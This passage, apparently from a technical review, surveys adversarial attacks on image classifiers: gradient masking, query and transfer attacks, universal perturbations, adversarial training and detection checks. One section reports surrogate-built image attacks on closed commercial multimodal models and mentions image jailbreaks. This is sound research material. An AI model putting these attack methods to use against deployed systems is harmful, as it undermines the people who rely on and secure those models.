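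The quadratic network from the two-spheres experiment falls between these cases. The orientation of its ellipsoidal boundary depends on the training examples. For a simplified version of its errors, Głuch and Urbanke proved that the minimum number of queries is proportional to the number of dimensions, d. They expect about d² queries to be enough against the real network, because an ellipsoid has about d² parameters. In 500 dimensions, that is 250,000 queries, ignoring constant factors.

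Higher accuracy also raises the minimum number of queries, but slowly. Let δ be the error rate and η the error rate under the best possible attack. If the probability that training produces a model that misclassifies any given input is at most C·δ, the attacker needs at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)) queries. For the quadratic network, whose estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ rose to about one half under attack, this minimum is only 64 queries with C = 1.

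These results offer little assurance for a photograph classifier. They concern artificial two-class tasks and measure success over all inputs, so they set no minimum for fooling a model on one picture of a panda. The bound also disappears when one attack plan works on most of the networks that training could produce. Nakkiran's PGD examples, made on one network, fooled a newly trained network slightly more than half as often as they fooled the original, with no queries to the new network.

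Głuch and Urbanke also describe a defence that adds randomness to any classifier and at most doubles its error rate. It guarantees that an attacker needs roughly D/(√d × ε) queries, where D is the distance between the classes, d is the number of input dimensions and ε is the length of the perturbation. For a picture of the panda's size, √d is 388. Ignoring constant factors, a guarantee of even ten queries covers only perturbations shorter than 1/3,880 of the distance between the classes.

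### Defences that hid the gradient

A defender might try to make the slopes useless to attackers who depend on them. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways defences do this. Some include a step with no usable slope, such as a non-differentiable one. Others add randomness, so the slopes differ between runs. A third group passes the picture through a network many times, which can make the slopes explode or shrink towards zero.

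This gives no real protection, as a simple change to GoogLeNet shows. Multiplying all its logits by 1,000 would change no label or boundary, but on the panda photograph, the confidence in "panda" would round to exactly 1 and every other confidence to 0. The loss and all 150,528 slopes would then be zero, so FGSM would have no signs to use. The altered panda from the original experiment would still be classified as "gibbon", and an attacker could recover the slopes by dividing the logits by 1,000.

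*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports the same weakness in published defences. It examines nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that were supposed to withstand white-box attacks but offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers developed techniques to overcome each of the three kinds of masking, which showed that high accuracy against ordinary gradient attacks had been misleading.

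When black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail, that is a strong warning sign, according to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020). Someone with the parameters can do everything a black-box attacker can, so this result means the white-box test used unreliable gradients. Evaluators later turned five such signs into a routine checklist. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the checklist does not cover every case of gradient masking, so a defence can pass it and still be weak.

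### Defences that distort the scores

Operators of online models can keep the parameters secret, but they must still return answers to users. *Blacklight* (2020) noted that even the most efficient query attacks of the time sent thousands of inputs for one adversarial example, nearly all of them close copies of one picture. An operator can look for such sequences, or alter the returned scores so that the attacker cannot tell which changes to the picture help.

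Random noise only partly protects a model, because an attacker can average it away over repeated queries. Javeri and colleagues tested a defence that adds noise to the input on a CIFAR-10 network. Square Attack's success rate fell only from 99.38% to 80.52%, and the network lost 1% of its accuracy on clean pictures.

A defence called AAA, published in 2022, distorts the scores by a fixed rule. It divides the range of possible leads for the right class into intervals and, in its first version, reverses the scale inside each one, so the reported lead rises when the attacker reduces the true lead. An attacker who suspects this can favour changes that raise the reported lead. Dashed Line Defense, by Fu and colleagues, breaks each interval into many short pieces. The reported lead moves in the same direction as the true lead on some pieces and in the opposite direction on the others.

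The table shows the share of ImageNet pictures that a WideResNet-50 still classified correctly after up to 2,500 queries of Square Attack. The model classified all the pictures correctly before the attack. "Reversing" means the attack switches direction when it stops making progress, and "annealing" means it sometimes accepts a change that seems to make things worse.

| Defence | Standard attack | Reversing | Annealing |
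|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 5.9% | 58.1% |
| AAA, first version | 73.4% | 22.2% | 61.9% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 72.3% | 71.9% | 60.9% |

Dashed Line Defense held up far better than AAA against reversing. Fu and colleagues take 60.9% as its worst case, but an attack designed more carefully for this defence might lower that figure considerably. The first row shows that the annealing attack is weak, since it left 58.1% of the pictures correctly classified even with no defence. Withstanding it is therefore little evidence of a strong defence.

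Javeri and colleagues' defence uses the network's slopes to look for misleading scores, whose apparent slopes point away from the true slopes. It keeps the top label and limits how far the scores may move. On a Vision Transformer for ImageNet, the defence cut Square Attack's success rate within 1,000 queries from 97.9% to 33.8%. Two attacks adapted to such defences reached 24.0% and 30.1%, less than the unmodified attack's 33.8%, so stronger attacks on the defence are probably possible.

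Javeri and colleagues measured an average angle of about 25° to 28° between the apparent and true slopes on ten CIFAR-10 pictures. A step 28° off the true slope still makes 88% of the progress of an ideal step of the same length, so the angle alone does not obviously explain such a large fall in the success rate. They acknowledge that their measurements do not establish the cause.

The defence also makes the model take about 15% longer to answer and makes its scores less trustworthy. It changed the class probabilities of an ImageNet picture by a total of 0.58 on average, about twice as much as most of the other defences in the comparison. This may be unacceptable to a user who needs to know how certain the model is.

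Both defences keep the predicted label, which is convenient for users but leaves every decision boundary in place. Fu and colleagues state that their method neither helps nor hinders a label-only attack. Adversarial training moves the boundaries. Zheng and colleagues found that adding noise to the input mainly made attacks take more queries, while adversarial training made them fail more often for a similar number of queries. In Yuan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, GuidedRay succeeded with 5,000 queries in 81.0% of attacks on an ordinary network and 5.7% of attacks on an adversarially trained one. Distorting the scores also gives no protection against an attacker who prepares the adversarial image on another model and sends it once.

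## Can an attacker succeed without querying the target?

An attacker can often fool a model without querying it, by crafting an adversarial image against a surrogate model trained for the same task. If the image also fools the target, it is said to transfer. Attackers have much more success causing any error this way than causing a specific one, and they usually have to change the image more than in the panda example.

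In his article for general readers, Goodfellow called it a myth that an attacker needs access to the model. An attacker can train his own model, make adversarial examples for it and use them against a model whose internals he has never seen, even if the two differ in design and training data. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which Goodfellow co-wrote, supports this with a thought experiment in which an operator returns only the top label. This hides the model's gradients but corrects none of its errors, and the attacker can look for those errors with a surrogate model whose gradients he can compute.

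There is also a case that attackers need to query the target. Random changes almost never work, so the attacker has to find a direction that does, and some of the best-known surrogate attacks found it partly by querying the target. In 2018 Goodfellow wrote that an attacker who trains a model only on their own data "relies somewhat on luck", because not every example transfers. Training the surrogate to mimic the target improves the odds but requires queries.

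### The first measurements

Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer in their 2013 paper. They split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and trained two networks of different sizes on the first half. They trained a third network, the same size as the first, on the second half. All three got about 2% of the clean test digits wrong. The researchers then altered the test digits to fool the first network and tested the other two on them. The table gives the share of altered digits each network got wrong.

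| Test digits | First network | Other size, same half | Same size, other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fooled the first network | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same change, enlarged | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise as strong as the enlarged change | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest change that fools the first network stops just past that network's boundary, so it fails on any network whose boundary lies slightly further out. Enlarging the change from a typical 0.062 per pixel to 0.1 made it fool the other networks far more often. The 43% result for the third network is the most informative, because the first and third networks shared no training digits.

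A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether different models also make the same mistake. They took altered digits that a deep maxout network had misclassified and gave them to two simpler models. A softmax classifier chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 54.6% of the time, and an RBF network did so 16.0% of the time. Among digits that both models in a pair got wrong, the agreement was 84.6% for the softmax classifier and 54.3% for the RBF network, compared with the 11% expected if wrong answers were spread evenly across the nine other digits. Together, these figures imply that the softmax classifier misclassified about 65% of the altered digits and the RBF network about 29%.

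They also trained an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined, from twelve maxout networks that differed only in the random choices made during training. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% when the attack was designed against the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it was designed against just one member. This was an easy case for transfer, since the twelve networks had the same design and training digits, and the step of 0.25 was visible.

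Adversarial examples also transferred between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the examples made on the ordinary network, which in turn misclassified 40.9% of those made on the adversarially trained one. These figures do not show which network was the better surrogate, because the targets were not equally hard to fool. Attacking the adversarially trained network directly produced a slightly lower error rate, 17.9%, which is a small sign of masked gradients. OpenAI later described adversarial training as accidentally hiding gradients to some extent.

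### Surrogates that copy the target

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked a digit classifier that they could use only through the website of MetaMind, a company offering automated training. The classifier returned only labels. The researchers wrote 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and trained a surrogate on the target's labels for them. They then made a copy of every digit, shifted in a direction chosen using the surrogate's slopes, and had the target label the copies. The copies lie where the surrogate's outputs change quickly, so their labels give the most information about the target's boundaries. After six doublings, the training set had 6,400 labelled digits.

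The surrogate classified only 67.00% of clean test digits correctly, but MetaMind's network misclassified 78.72% of the digits altered using it. When the surrogate's training started from 150 real MNIST digits instead, its accuracy rose to 81.20% and MetaMind's misclassification rate on altered digits rose to 84.24%. Papernot and colleagues also used logistic regression surrogates to attack models hosted by Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered inputs, respectively. The changes to the digits in the MetaMind attack were large, at 0.3 per pixel, or about 77 of the 255 grey levels.

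These attacks used queries, so they do not show that an attacker can succeed without them, but they needed few per input. The same surrogate served for all 10,000 test digits, so the attacker made less than one training query per digit, whereas the query attacks on single photographs needed a hundred or more each. The queries had to resemble real inputs, because the surrogates failed to learn when the researchers queried the target with random noise.

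Papernot and colleagues concluded that the surrogate's design had a limited effect. This is open to doubt, because transfer ranged from 43.48% to 75.74% across nine designs at a step of 0.4, and removing all the convolutional layers caused the largest drop. They also noticed that MetaMind's network labelled most of the strongly altered digits as 4s or 8s. If many models tend to assign altered inputs to a few classes, part of the agreement between the maxout and softmax classifiers came from this tendency.

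The surrogate can use a different kind of learning algorithm from the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) bases attacks on remote classifiers partly on transfer between different techniques, and Goodfellow gives support vector machines and decision trees as an example.

### Photographs, and no queries at all

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) ran a stricter test in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They took five ready-made ImageNet networks, including GoogLeNet, and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. They altered the photographs using either one network or four together, then tested the altered photographs on a network they had not used to make the changes. The table gives the range of success rates on that network.

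| Goal | One surrogate | Four surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 61–95% | 94–100% |
| A chosen wrong class | 0–4% | 11–46% |

An attacker who wants any error succeeds if the network picks any of the 999 wrong classes out of 1,000. A single chosen class takes up a much smaller region of the input space, and its position varies more between networks. Liu and colleagues examined flat slices through the space around one photograph and found at most 21 different labels in a slice, so most classes did not appear in a given slice at all. Using four surrogates helps because a change that works on all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. GoogLeNet was the hardest network to push into a chosen class, with 11% success, although it misclassified 95% of the photographs when any error counted.

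A typical pixel value in these tests moved by about 17 to 30 grey levels, while the panda's moved by one or two. Liu and colleagues also made examples with a typical change below 2, which fooled the network they were made on but did not transfer well to others. The panda picture would therefore probably not have reliably fooled other networks, and a picture prepared on another network with such a small change would probably have failed on GoogLeNet.

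They then sent their pictures to Clarifai, a commercial classification service whose training data and design they did not know. Among the pictures aimed at a chosen class, Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the true content to 76% of those made on four surrogates and 57% of those made on one. It gave labels close to the chosen class less often, to 18% and 2% respectively. For example, a photograph of rosehips aimed at "stupa", a Buddhist monument, received labels including "Buddha" and "temple". Clarifai used its own list of labels, so the researchers had to judge by eye whether a label was close enough to the chosen class.

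Building those pictures took no queries, so they are the clearest early support for Goodfellow's position. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) draws the same contrast with Papernot's method, but stresses that only 18% of the targeted examples transferred. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes an entry whose untargeted attack, with changes of up to 16 grey levels, fooled a held-out Inception v4 on 91.69% of pictures and a held-out adversarially trained network on 62.76%, but its developers concluded that their targeted attack "does not transfer well".

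### Why do different models share weaknesses?

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble one linear classifier. Such a classifier learns nearly the same weights from different samples of the data, so changing each pixel in the direction that raises one model's loss also raises another's. Goodfellow later illustrated this with two logistic regressions that had similar weights despite being trained on different sets of 3s and 7s. In the 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that the hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake.

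It fits large photographs less well. Liu and colleagues found that the input gradients of their ImageNet networks were almost at right angles to one another. The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) mentions a related finding that different ImageNet models do not have similar weights, and suggests that similar weights may be a feature of small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10.

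An attack computed on a surrogate model can work even if the surrogate's gradient is nearly at right angles to the target's, provided the step is large enough. In the worked example, the panda's step succeeded only if the attacker got about 78% of the signs right. Transfer tests often allow 16 grey levels, which is 9 to 18 times the panda's step, depending on the pixel scale. If the logits stayed linear that far, 52% or 53% of the signs would be enough. Two gradients that agree on 53% of their signs have a cosine similarity of only about 0.06 if all the slopes have the same size, but this is still much larger than the 0.0026, positive or negative, that is typical of random patterns.

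The positions of the boundaries matter as well as their slopes. In the slices that Liu and colleagues drew, all five networks' boundaries around the correct class lined up closely. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured the distances on MNIST in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). One network's boundary was 1.64 from a typical digit in the adversarial direction, and a second network's boundary was on average 0.32 from the first. A perturbation slightly longer than needed to cross the first boundary will therefore usually cross both. When the second network was adversarially trained, the average distance between the boundaries rose to 0.63, still far too little to stop a perturbation of length 5.

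Tramèr and colleagues also counted the directions that work. Suppose the loss rises in a straight line and a perturbation may be five times as long as the shortest one that succeeds. A direction then works if at least one fifth of its length points along the gradient. If k such directions are at right angles to one another, the squares of these fractions cannot add up to more than 1, so k can be at most 25. In general, the limit is

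k = 1/α²

rounded down, where α is the fraction required. It cannot exceed the number of inputs.

For two fully connected networks, they found an average of 44.28 directions per digit that fooled the surrogate, of which 24.87 also fooled the target. The second number is the source of the often-quoted figure of 25 shared dimensions, out of the 784 in an MNIST digit. The directions spanned a whole region of errors, as a random mixture of them, again of length 5, fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%. Two convolutional networks shared far fewer directions, with an average of 15.18 on the surrogate and only 2.24 on the target. GoogLeNet is convolutional, so 2.24 is probably the better guide to it, though neither figure comes from photographs.

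On a simple task, an attacker can find a direction that works against different models without using any model. Tramèr and colleagues subtracted the average image of a 7 from the average image of a 3 and shifted each digit along the difference, towards the other class. A shift of length 4 cut the accuracy of a linear model from 98.2% to 39%, of a fully connected network from 99.3% to 43%, and of a convolutional network from 99.9% to 76%. The altered images sometimes showed a faint trace of the other digit, but people could still read them. The attack needs only examples of the two classes, because every accurate model of this task has to respond to the difference between them.

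Fragile features that predict the label similarly explain transfer, because models trained on similar photographs tend to learn the same ones. On the superposition account, transfer also requires models to arrange their features similarly in their internal representations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) isolates the role of this arrangement with two networks that compute the same function through different internal representations. Any change to the input must affect both networks' outputs equally, but a change made directly to one network's internal values probably won't help an attacker when applied to the other.

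Adversarial examples don't always transfer, even between two accurate models that are both easy to fool. Tramèr and colleagues altered two pixels in the centre of images of 3s and 7s, giving them values with opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. A quadratic model can use this rule to predict the class perfectly, but a linear model cannot use it. Before the change, adversarial examples transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, each model was still easy to fool, the quadratic one by tampering with the signs of those two pixels, but neither attack worked on the other model.

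### One pattern for many pictures

Perturbations can transfer between pictures as well as between models. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes a model's answer on most pictures when added to them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such patterns from 10,000 training photographs. They went through the photographs in turn, and whenever the current pattern failed to change the label, they added the smallest further change that did. After each addition, they limited the pattern so that it shifted no value by more than 10 grey levels.

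The pattern made for GoogLeNet changed the network's label on 78.9% of 50,000 photographs that were not used to build it. For the five other networks, the figure was between 77.8% and 93.7%. A pattern built from only 500 photographs, one for every two classes, still worked on more than 30% of new ones. Many of the altered pictures received one of a few dominant labels, which the researchers suspect cover large regions of the space of pictures.

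The pattern computed for GoogLeNet also changed the labels on 39.2% to 46.2% of photographs when tested on other networks, and the one for VGG-19 changed at least 53.6%. An attacker could therefore compute a pattern once on a public network and add it to any photograph, without further calculation or any query to the target. The success rates are lower than for a perturbation computed for each photograph, and the change to the image is several times larger than in the panda example.

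The explanation again involves shared directions. For each photograph, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the shortest way across the boundary of CaffeNet, an older ImageNet network, and compared these directions across many photographs. A few directions accounted for most of them. The researchers then drew a random perturbation from the 100 most important of these directions, with a length about 4% of a typical picture's norm. It changed the label on nearly 38% of new pictures, compared with 10% for random noise of the same length and 85% for the universal pattern. If the boundaries around different photographs had faced in unrelated directions, a universal pattern would have needed to be about ten times longer, as long as the random noise that fools a typical picture.

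Training on universal perturbations helped only a little. Five extra passes through a training set that contained them lowered the success rate against one network from 93.7% to 76.2%. After a second round, it was 80.0%.

### How well do attacks transfer now?

Published success rates for transfer attacks are hard to compare. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed hundreds of papers and found no standard way of testing transfer, which may have biased the comparisons. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) argues that the usual tests overestimate transfer because they allow changes of up to 16 grey levels and count any error as a success. Under stricter rules, success on the target dropped substantially, even when the attack still worked in the white-box setting.

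Researchers in recent work agree that similarity between surrogate and target matters, but not on which kind. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) tested 2,000 ImageNet images and found that adversarially trained surrogates produced more transferable examples than ordinary ones. Adversarially trained targets resisted examples made on ordinary networks but were surprisingly vulnerable to those made on other adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training, a defence that many developers adopt, could therefore supply attackers with good surrogates.

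*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no clear link between a surrogate model's robustness and how well attacks made on it transfer. It ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness and picked one surrogate from each tenth of the ranking. The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, and ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate link. Despite the apparent contradiction, this result and the ImageNet study's can both hold, because the ImageNet study compared defended models with undefended ones, while this study compared defended models with one another.

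For multimodal models (language models that also accept images), transfer seems to depend most on the vision encoder, the network that converts an image into numbers for the language model. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested several hardened encoders on image captioning and questions about images. Adversarial examples transferred well between encoders of the same family but poorly between families, even though every system used the same language model.

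Attacks prepared without querying the target can fool closed commercial models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prepared pictures on open surrogates, without querying the targets, and then tested them on ten closed commercial models. They aimed to make each model respond as if it had seen a different picture, chosen by the attacker. They succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 36.2% and 44.0% for two earlier methods using the same surrogates. The success rates were 77.2% for GPT-5.4, 81.6% for Claude 4.6 and 80.9% for Gemini 3.1.

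This weakens the old rule that chosen errors do not transfer. The 77.1% is not directly comparable with the 11–46% that Liu and colleagues achieved, because matching the general content of another picture is easier than producing one exact class out of 1,000. The task is closer to their Clarifai test, where 18% of the pictures conveyed the chosen meaning. Other goals have proved harder, and *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* cites earlier findings that image jailbreaks (pictures altered to make a model give answers it should refuse) did not transfer between vision-language models.

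### Is the need for access a myth?

Goodfellow was right to call it a "myth" that an attacker needs access to the target, but attacks without access are less dependable than that word suggests. Blind search fails, so an attacker needs information about which direction to move the input. That information can come from the target's parameters, its answers, or a similar model. On a task as simple as telling 3s from 7s, it can also come from the average image of each class.

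An attacker cannot easily find a small input shift that fools the target without learning from the target or from a similar model, called a surrogate. The less the surrogate resembles the target, the larger the shift has to be. For a shift as small as the one in the panda example, the attacker would probably need GoogLeNet itself or a close copy.

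## Do today's classifiers still make this mistake?

Ordinary image classifiers still make the panda mistake, though the best defended ones make it much less often. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, attacked four publicly available CIFAR-10 networks with PGD, an attack that repeats small gradient steps. Changes of at most 4/255 per pixel value altered the network's prediction on 98% of the pictures, and changes of at most 8/255 altered it on all of them.

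A defence can aim to keep the classification correct, so that the network still labels the altered picture "panda". Or it can aim to lower the network's confidence when it is wrong, so that if it classifies the picture as "gibbon" with only 10% confidence, a person or another program can reject the result. Researchers have made more progress on the first aim.

### Training on the worst change

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to lower the average of two losses, one on the clean picture and one on the same picture after an FGSM step:

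½ · J(θ, x, y) + ½ · J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ), y)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes training a network on altered pictures that were recomputed throughout training, so the attack always matched the current network. On MNIST, this cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error rate on clean digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and then to 0.78% with a larger network. But when the trained network misclassified an altered digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%, compared with 97.6% before this training.

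Aleksander Madry and other researchers later stated the aim more generally, as a minimum over the network's parameters of a maximum over perturbations. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write it as

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here f is the network with parameters θ, L is the loss, E is the average over all pictures, and δ is any perturbation within the permitted size. The attacker chooses the δ that maximizes the loss on each picture, and the trainer adjusts θ to make the average of these maximum losses as low as possible.

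Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it. Goodfellow and colleagues used a single step, and Madry and colleagues used several steps of PGD. With ten steps, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains that the task also generally needs a larger network, because the decision boundary has to go around a whole region near each picture, not just a single point.

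The invented classifier with measurements a and b shows how the new aim changes what a network learns. Its most accurate score, 4a + 400b, gets 0.23% of clean inputs wrong. An attacker who can shift each measurement by 0.02 can lower the score by 0.02 × 404 = 8.08. This is slightly more than the score's average of 8, so the error rate rises to about 51%. The classifier with the lowest error under attack uses only a, because b averages just 0.01 and the attacker can reverse its sign. It gets 2.3% wrong without an attack and 2.5% with one. Ignoring b makes errors on clean inputs ten times as common, because b helps classify those inputs even though it is easy to attack.

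### How often do the best networks keep the right answer?

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly under attack. RobustBench, a public ranking, measures it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined all 186 adversarially trained models in the ranking. The table shows the most robust model in each category.

| Pictures | Largest permitted change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
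|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Max norm 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean norm 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | Max norm 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | Max norm 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so an unlisted network may do better. A stronger attack could also lower these figures, because AutoAttack does not find every adversarial example.

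The ImageNet row is the closest to the panda case. Its limit of four grey levels is more than twice the panda's step on either common pixel scale. The best network still correctly classifies about 79% of the pictures it got right before the attack. It would therefore probably withstand a step as small as the panda's on most photographs, but an attacker could still fool it on many others.

Robust networks make more errors on clean pictures. Bunzel found that the listed ImageNet models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on these pictures than ordinary models of the same design. This loss fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that networks use fragile patterns because those patterns help to predict the class. The loss does not prove that view, because fitting whole regions around pictures is also harder, and a network that is too small or has too little data will do it badly.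 The average clean accuracy of the listed ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024, so at least part of the early loss was avoidable.

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far more computing power could raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of several sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula to the results. With perfect synthetic data, the formula is

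loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. A larger network reduces the first term and more data reduces the second, but neither reduces E. Their best network reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy, for changes of up to 8/255, after training on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic.

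The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while all their experiments together took a little over 10²². Extrapolating this far is very uncertain, but the estimate suggests that scaling up current methods cannot by itself solve even this small problem.

These results also help to identify the cause of the panda error. Adversarial training moves the boundaries farther from the photographs while leaving the nearly linear units and the number of pixel values unchanged. So neither the units nor the number of pixel values forces a boundary to lie as close to a photograph as GoogLeNet's did.

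Adversarial training may not remove the underlying problem. In a comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Wei Dai argues that it only treats symptoms, for example by making a network give less weight to particular features. He also points out that the trainer must specify in advance which changes an attacker may make. The figures in the table are consistent with this criticism, since each applies to one norm and one size of change.

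### Are robust networks less confident when they are wrong?

Adversarial training can make a network less confident in its wrong answers, but only indirectly. Its loss falls as the network becomes more confident in the correct label throughout the permitted region, and it has no term for confidence outside that region. But if the slopes become smaller, the wrong class's score rises more slowly after the picture crosses the boundary. This fits the fall from 97.6% to 81.4% in the first experiment and the later finding in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* that adversarial training reduces overconfidence. An average of 81.4% is still far too high for a system to reject wrong answers by their confidence alone.

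However, the logits of a robust network can show which answers an attacker could easily change. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) compared the highest logit's lead over the second highest with each test picture's max-norm distance to the nearest decision boundary. They estimated that distance with an attack that looks for the smallest successful change.

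Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if the lead and the distance rank all pictures in the same order. They prove that a threshold on the lead can separate fragile answers from robust ones without error, whatever distance counts as fragile, if and only if the network is margin-consistent. For a linear score, the distance is the lead divided by the sum of the slopes' absolute values, so the two rankings agree if that sum is the same for every picture. They suggest a similar explanation for deep networks, that the internal representation stretches distances by about the same factor everywhere.

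They tested 32 adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of picture pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For 30 of the networks, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85, so at least 84% of pairs were in the same order. It was 0.28 and 0.43 for the other two, which were trained with methods that try to increase the distance to the boundary directly.

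The lead was therefore a useful but imperfect warning. Ngnawé and colleagues called an answer fragile if a change of 8/255 could alter it, and set the threshold to catch 95% of fragile answers. In the 30 networks, that threshold also flagged between 12% and 33% of the robust answers. In the two exceptions, it flagged about 83% of them, although a small extra network trained to estimate the distance reduced this to 51% in one and 33% in the other.

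A fragile answer can still be correct, so flagging it does not correct an error. Flagging can also create a lot of work. For one ResNet-18 trained by Madry's method, with 81.85% clean accuracy and 36.91% robust accuracy, a fragility threshold would flag more than half of all test pictures.

The method also works best on inputs that haven't yet been attacked. Ngnawé and colleagues noticed that the adversarial examples from their distance measurements had very small leads, so the threshold would have caught them. But the attack that produced those examples stops near the boundary, while the altered panda in the worked example had a lead of about 4.9. The researchers left the study of inputs designed to evade the check to later work.

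### When does stability tell more than confidence?

Another check is to change the picture slightly and see whether the answer changes. Kalita and Singh applied six mild changes to each picture: a 2-degree rotation, small increases in brightness and contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their stability score combines the share of these changes that didn't alter the label with the average shift in confidence. To compare this score with softmax confidence, they computed how often each measure was higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 being the result expected from guessing.

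On clean pictures, confidence was the better guide. For 16 combinations of convolutional network and dataset, it scored 0.876 on average and stability scored 0.819, although the stability check took 8 to 15 times as long. Kalita and Singh explain this with a simple inequality. A label changes only if the highest logit falls, or another rises, by enough to close the lead between them. If the mild change moves the whole list of logits by a Euclidean distance d, this can happen only when

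lead ≤ √2 · d

The mild changes moved the logits of correctly and wrongly classified pictures by similar distances. Whether a label changed therefore depended mostly on how far the top logit led the next one, which can be measured on the clean picture.

An attack reverses the comparison because it raises the lead of the wrong class. Kalita and Singh attacked 14 ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with PGD and tested how well stability and confidence separated clean pictures from attacked ones. With changes of up to 2/255, stability scored 0.83 and confidence 0.37. With changes of up to 8/255, they scored 0.73 and 0.02. A score of 0.02 means that in about 98% of pairs of one clean and one attacked picture, the network was more confident about the attacked one. Strong attacks therefore still usually make ordinary networks highly confident in the wrong class.

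An attacker who knows about the check can also try to make the wrong answer stable. When Kalita and Singh gave this goal a large weight, attacked pictures became more stable than clean ones, and the detection score fell to 0.09. But at 4/255 the attack changed only 6% of the answers, down from 98%. With a smaller weight, it changed 70% of the answers, and the detection score was 0.67, not far above guessing. This second version is the more serious threat to the check, and a better-designed attack might improve on it.

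### Models that handle both pictures and text

Large vision-language models cope well with mild image changes that aren't designed to mislead them. Kalita and Singh gave one such model 60 clean pictures and 360 pictures that each had one of their six changes. It named the original class every time. Like a random-noise test, this gives little evidence of how the model would handle changes designed to mislead it.

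In an earlier test, Bartoldson and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 pictures to fool their best network, then showed GPT-4 the 2,629 altered pictures that the network got wrong. GPT-4 labelled 44.12% of them correctly, while three people averaged about 64%. The researchers did not test GPT-4 on the clean versions, so some of its errors may have come from the pictures' tiny size rather than from the alterations.

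Transfer attacks by Nie and colleagues on closed commercial models showed that newer models still have this weakness. Defences designed for adversarial changes help on narrower tasks. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that a defended classifier kept 68.93% robust accuracy on OxfordPets, a collection of cat and dog photographs, when each pixel value could change by up to 4/255. Sorting pets by breed is a much smaller task than sorting images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so this result does not show that the classifier is more robust than the best ImageNet network.

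### Changes that also fool people

People also make some of the errors that robust networks still make. In the test by Bartoldson and colleagues, the three people did about 25% worse on the attacked pictures than on the originals. The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Leaving out all the pictures that the attack could make invalid raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

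Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 90.46% by adding the pictures that the network got right and assuming that people would get them right too. This is close to the plateau that their formula predicts. The agreement is suggestive, but all three participants belonged to the research team, and the attack had targeted a network rather than people.

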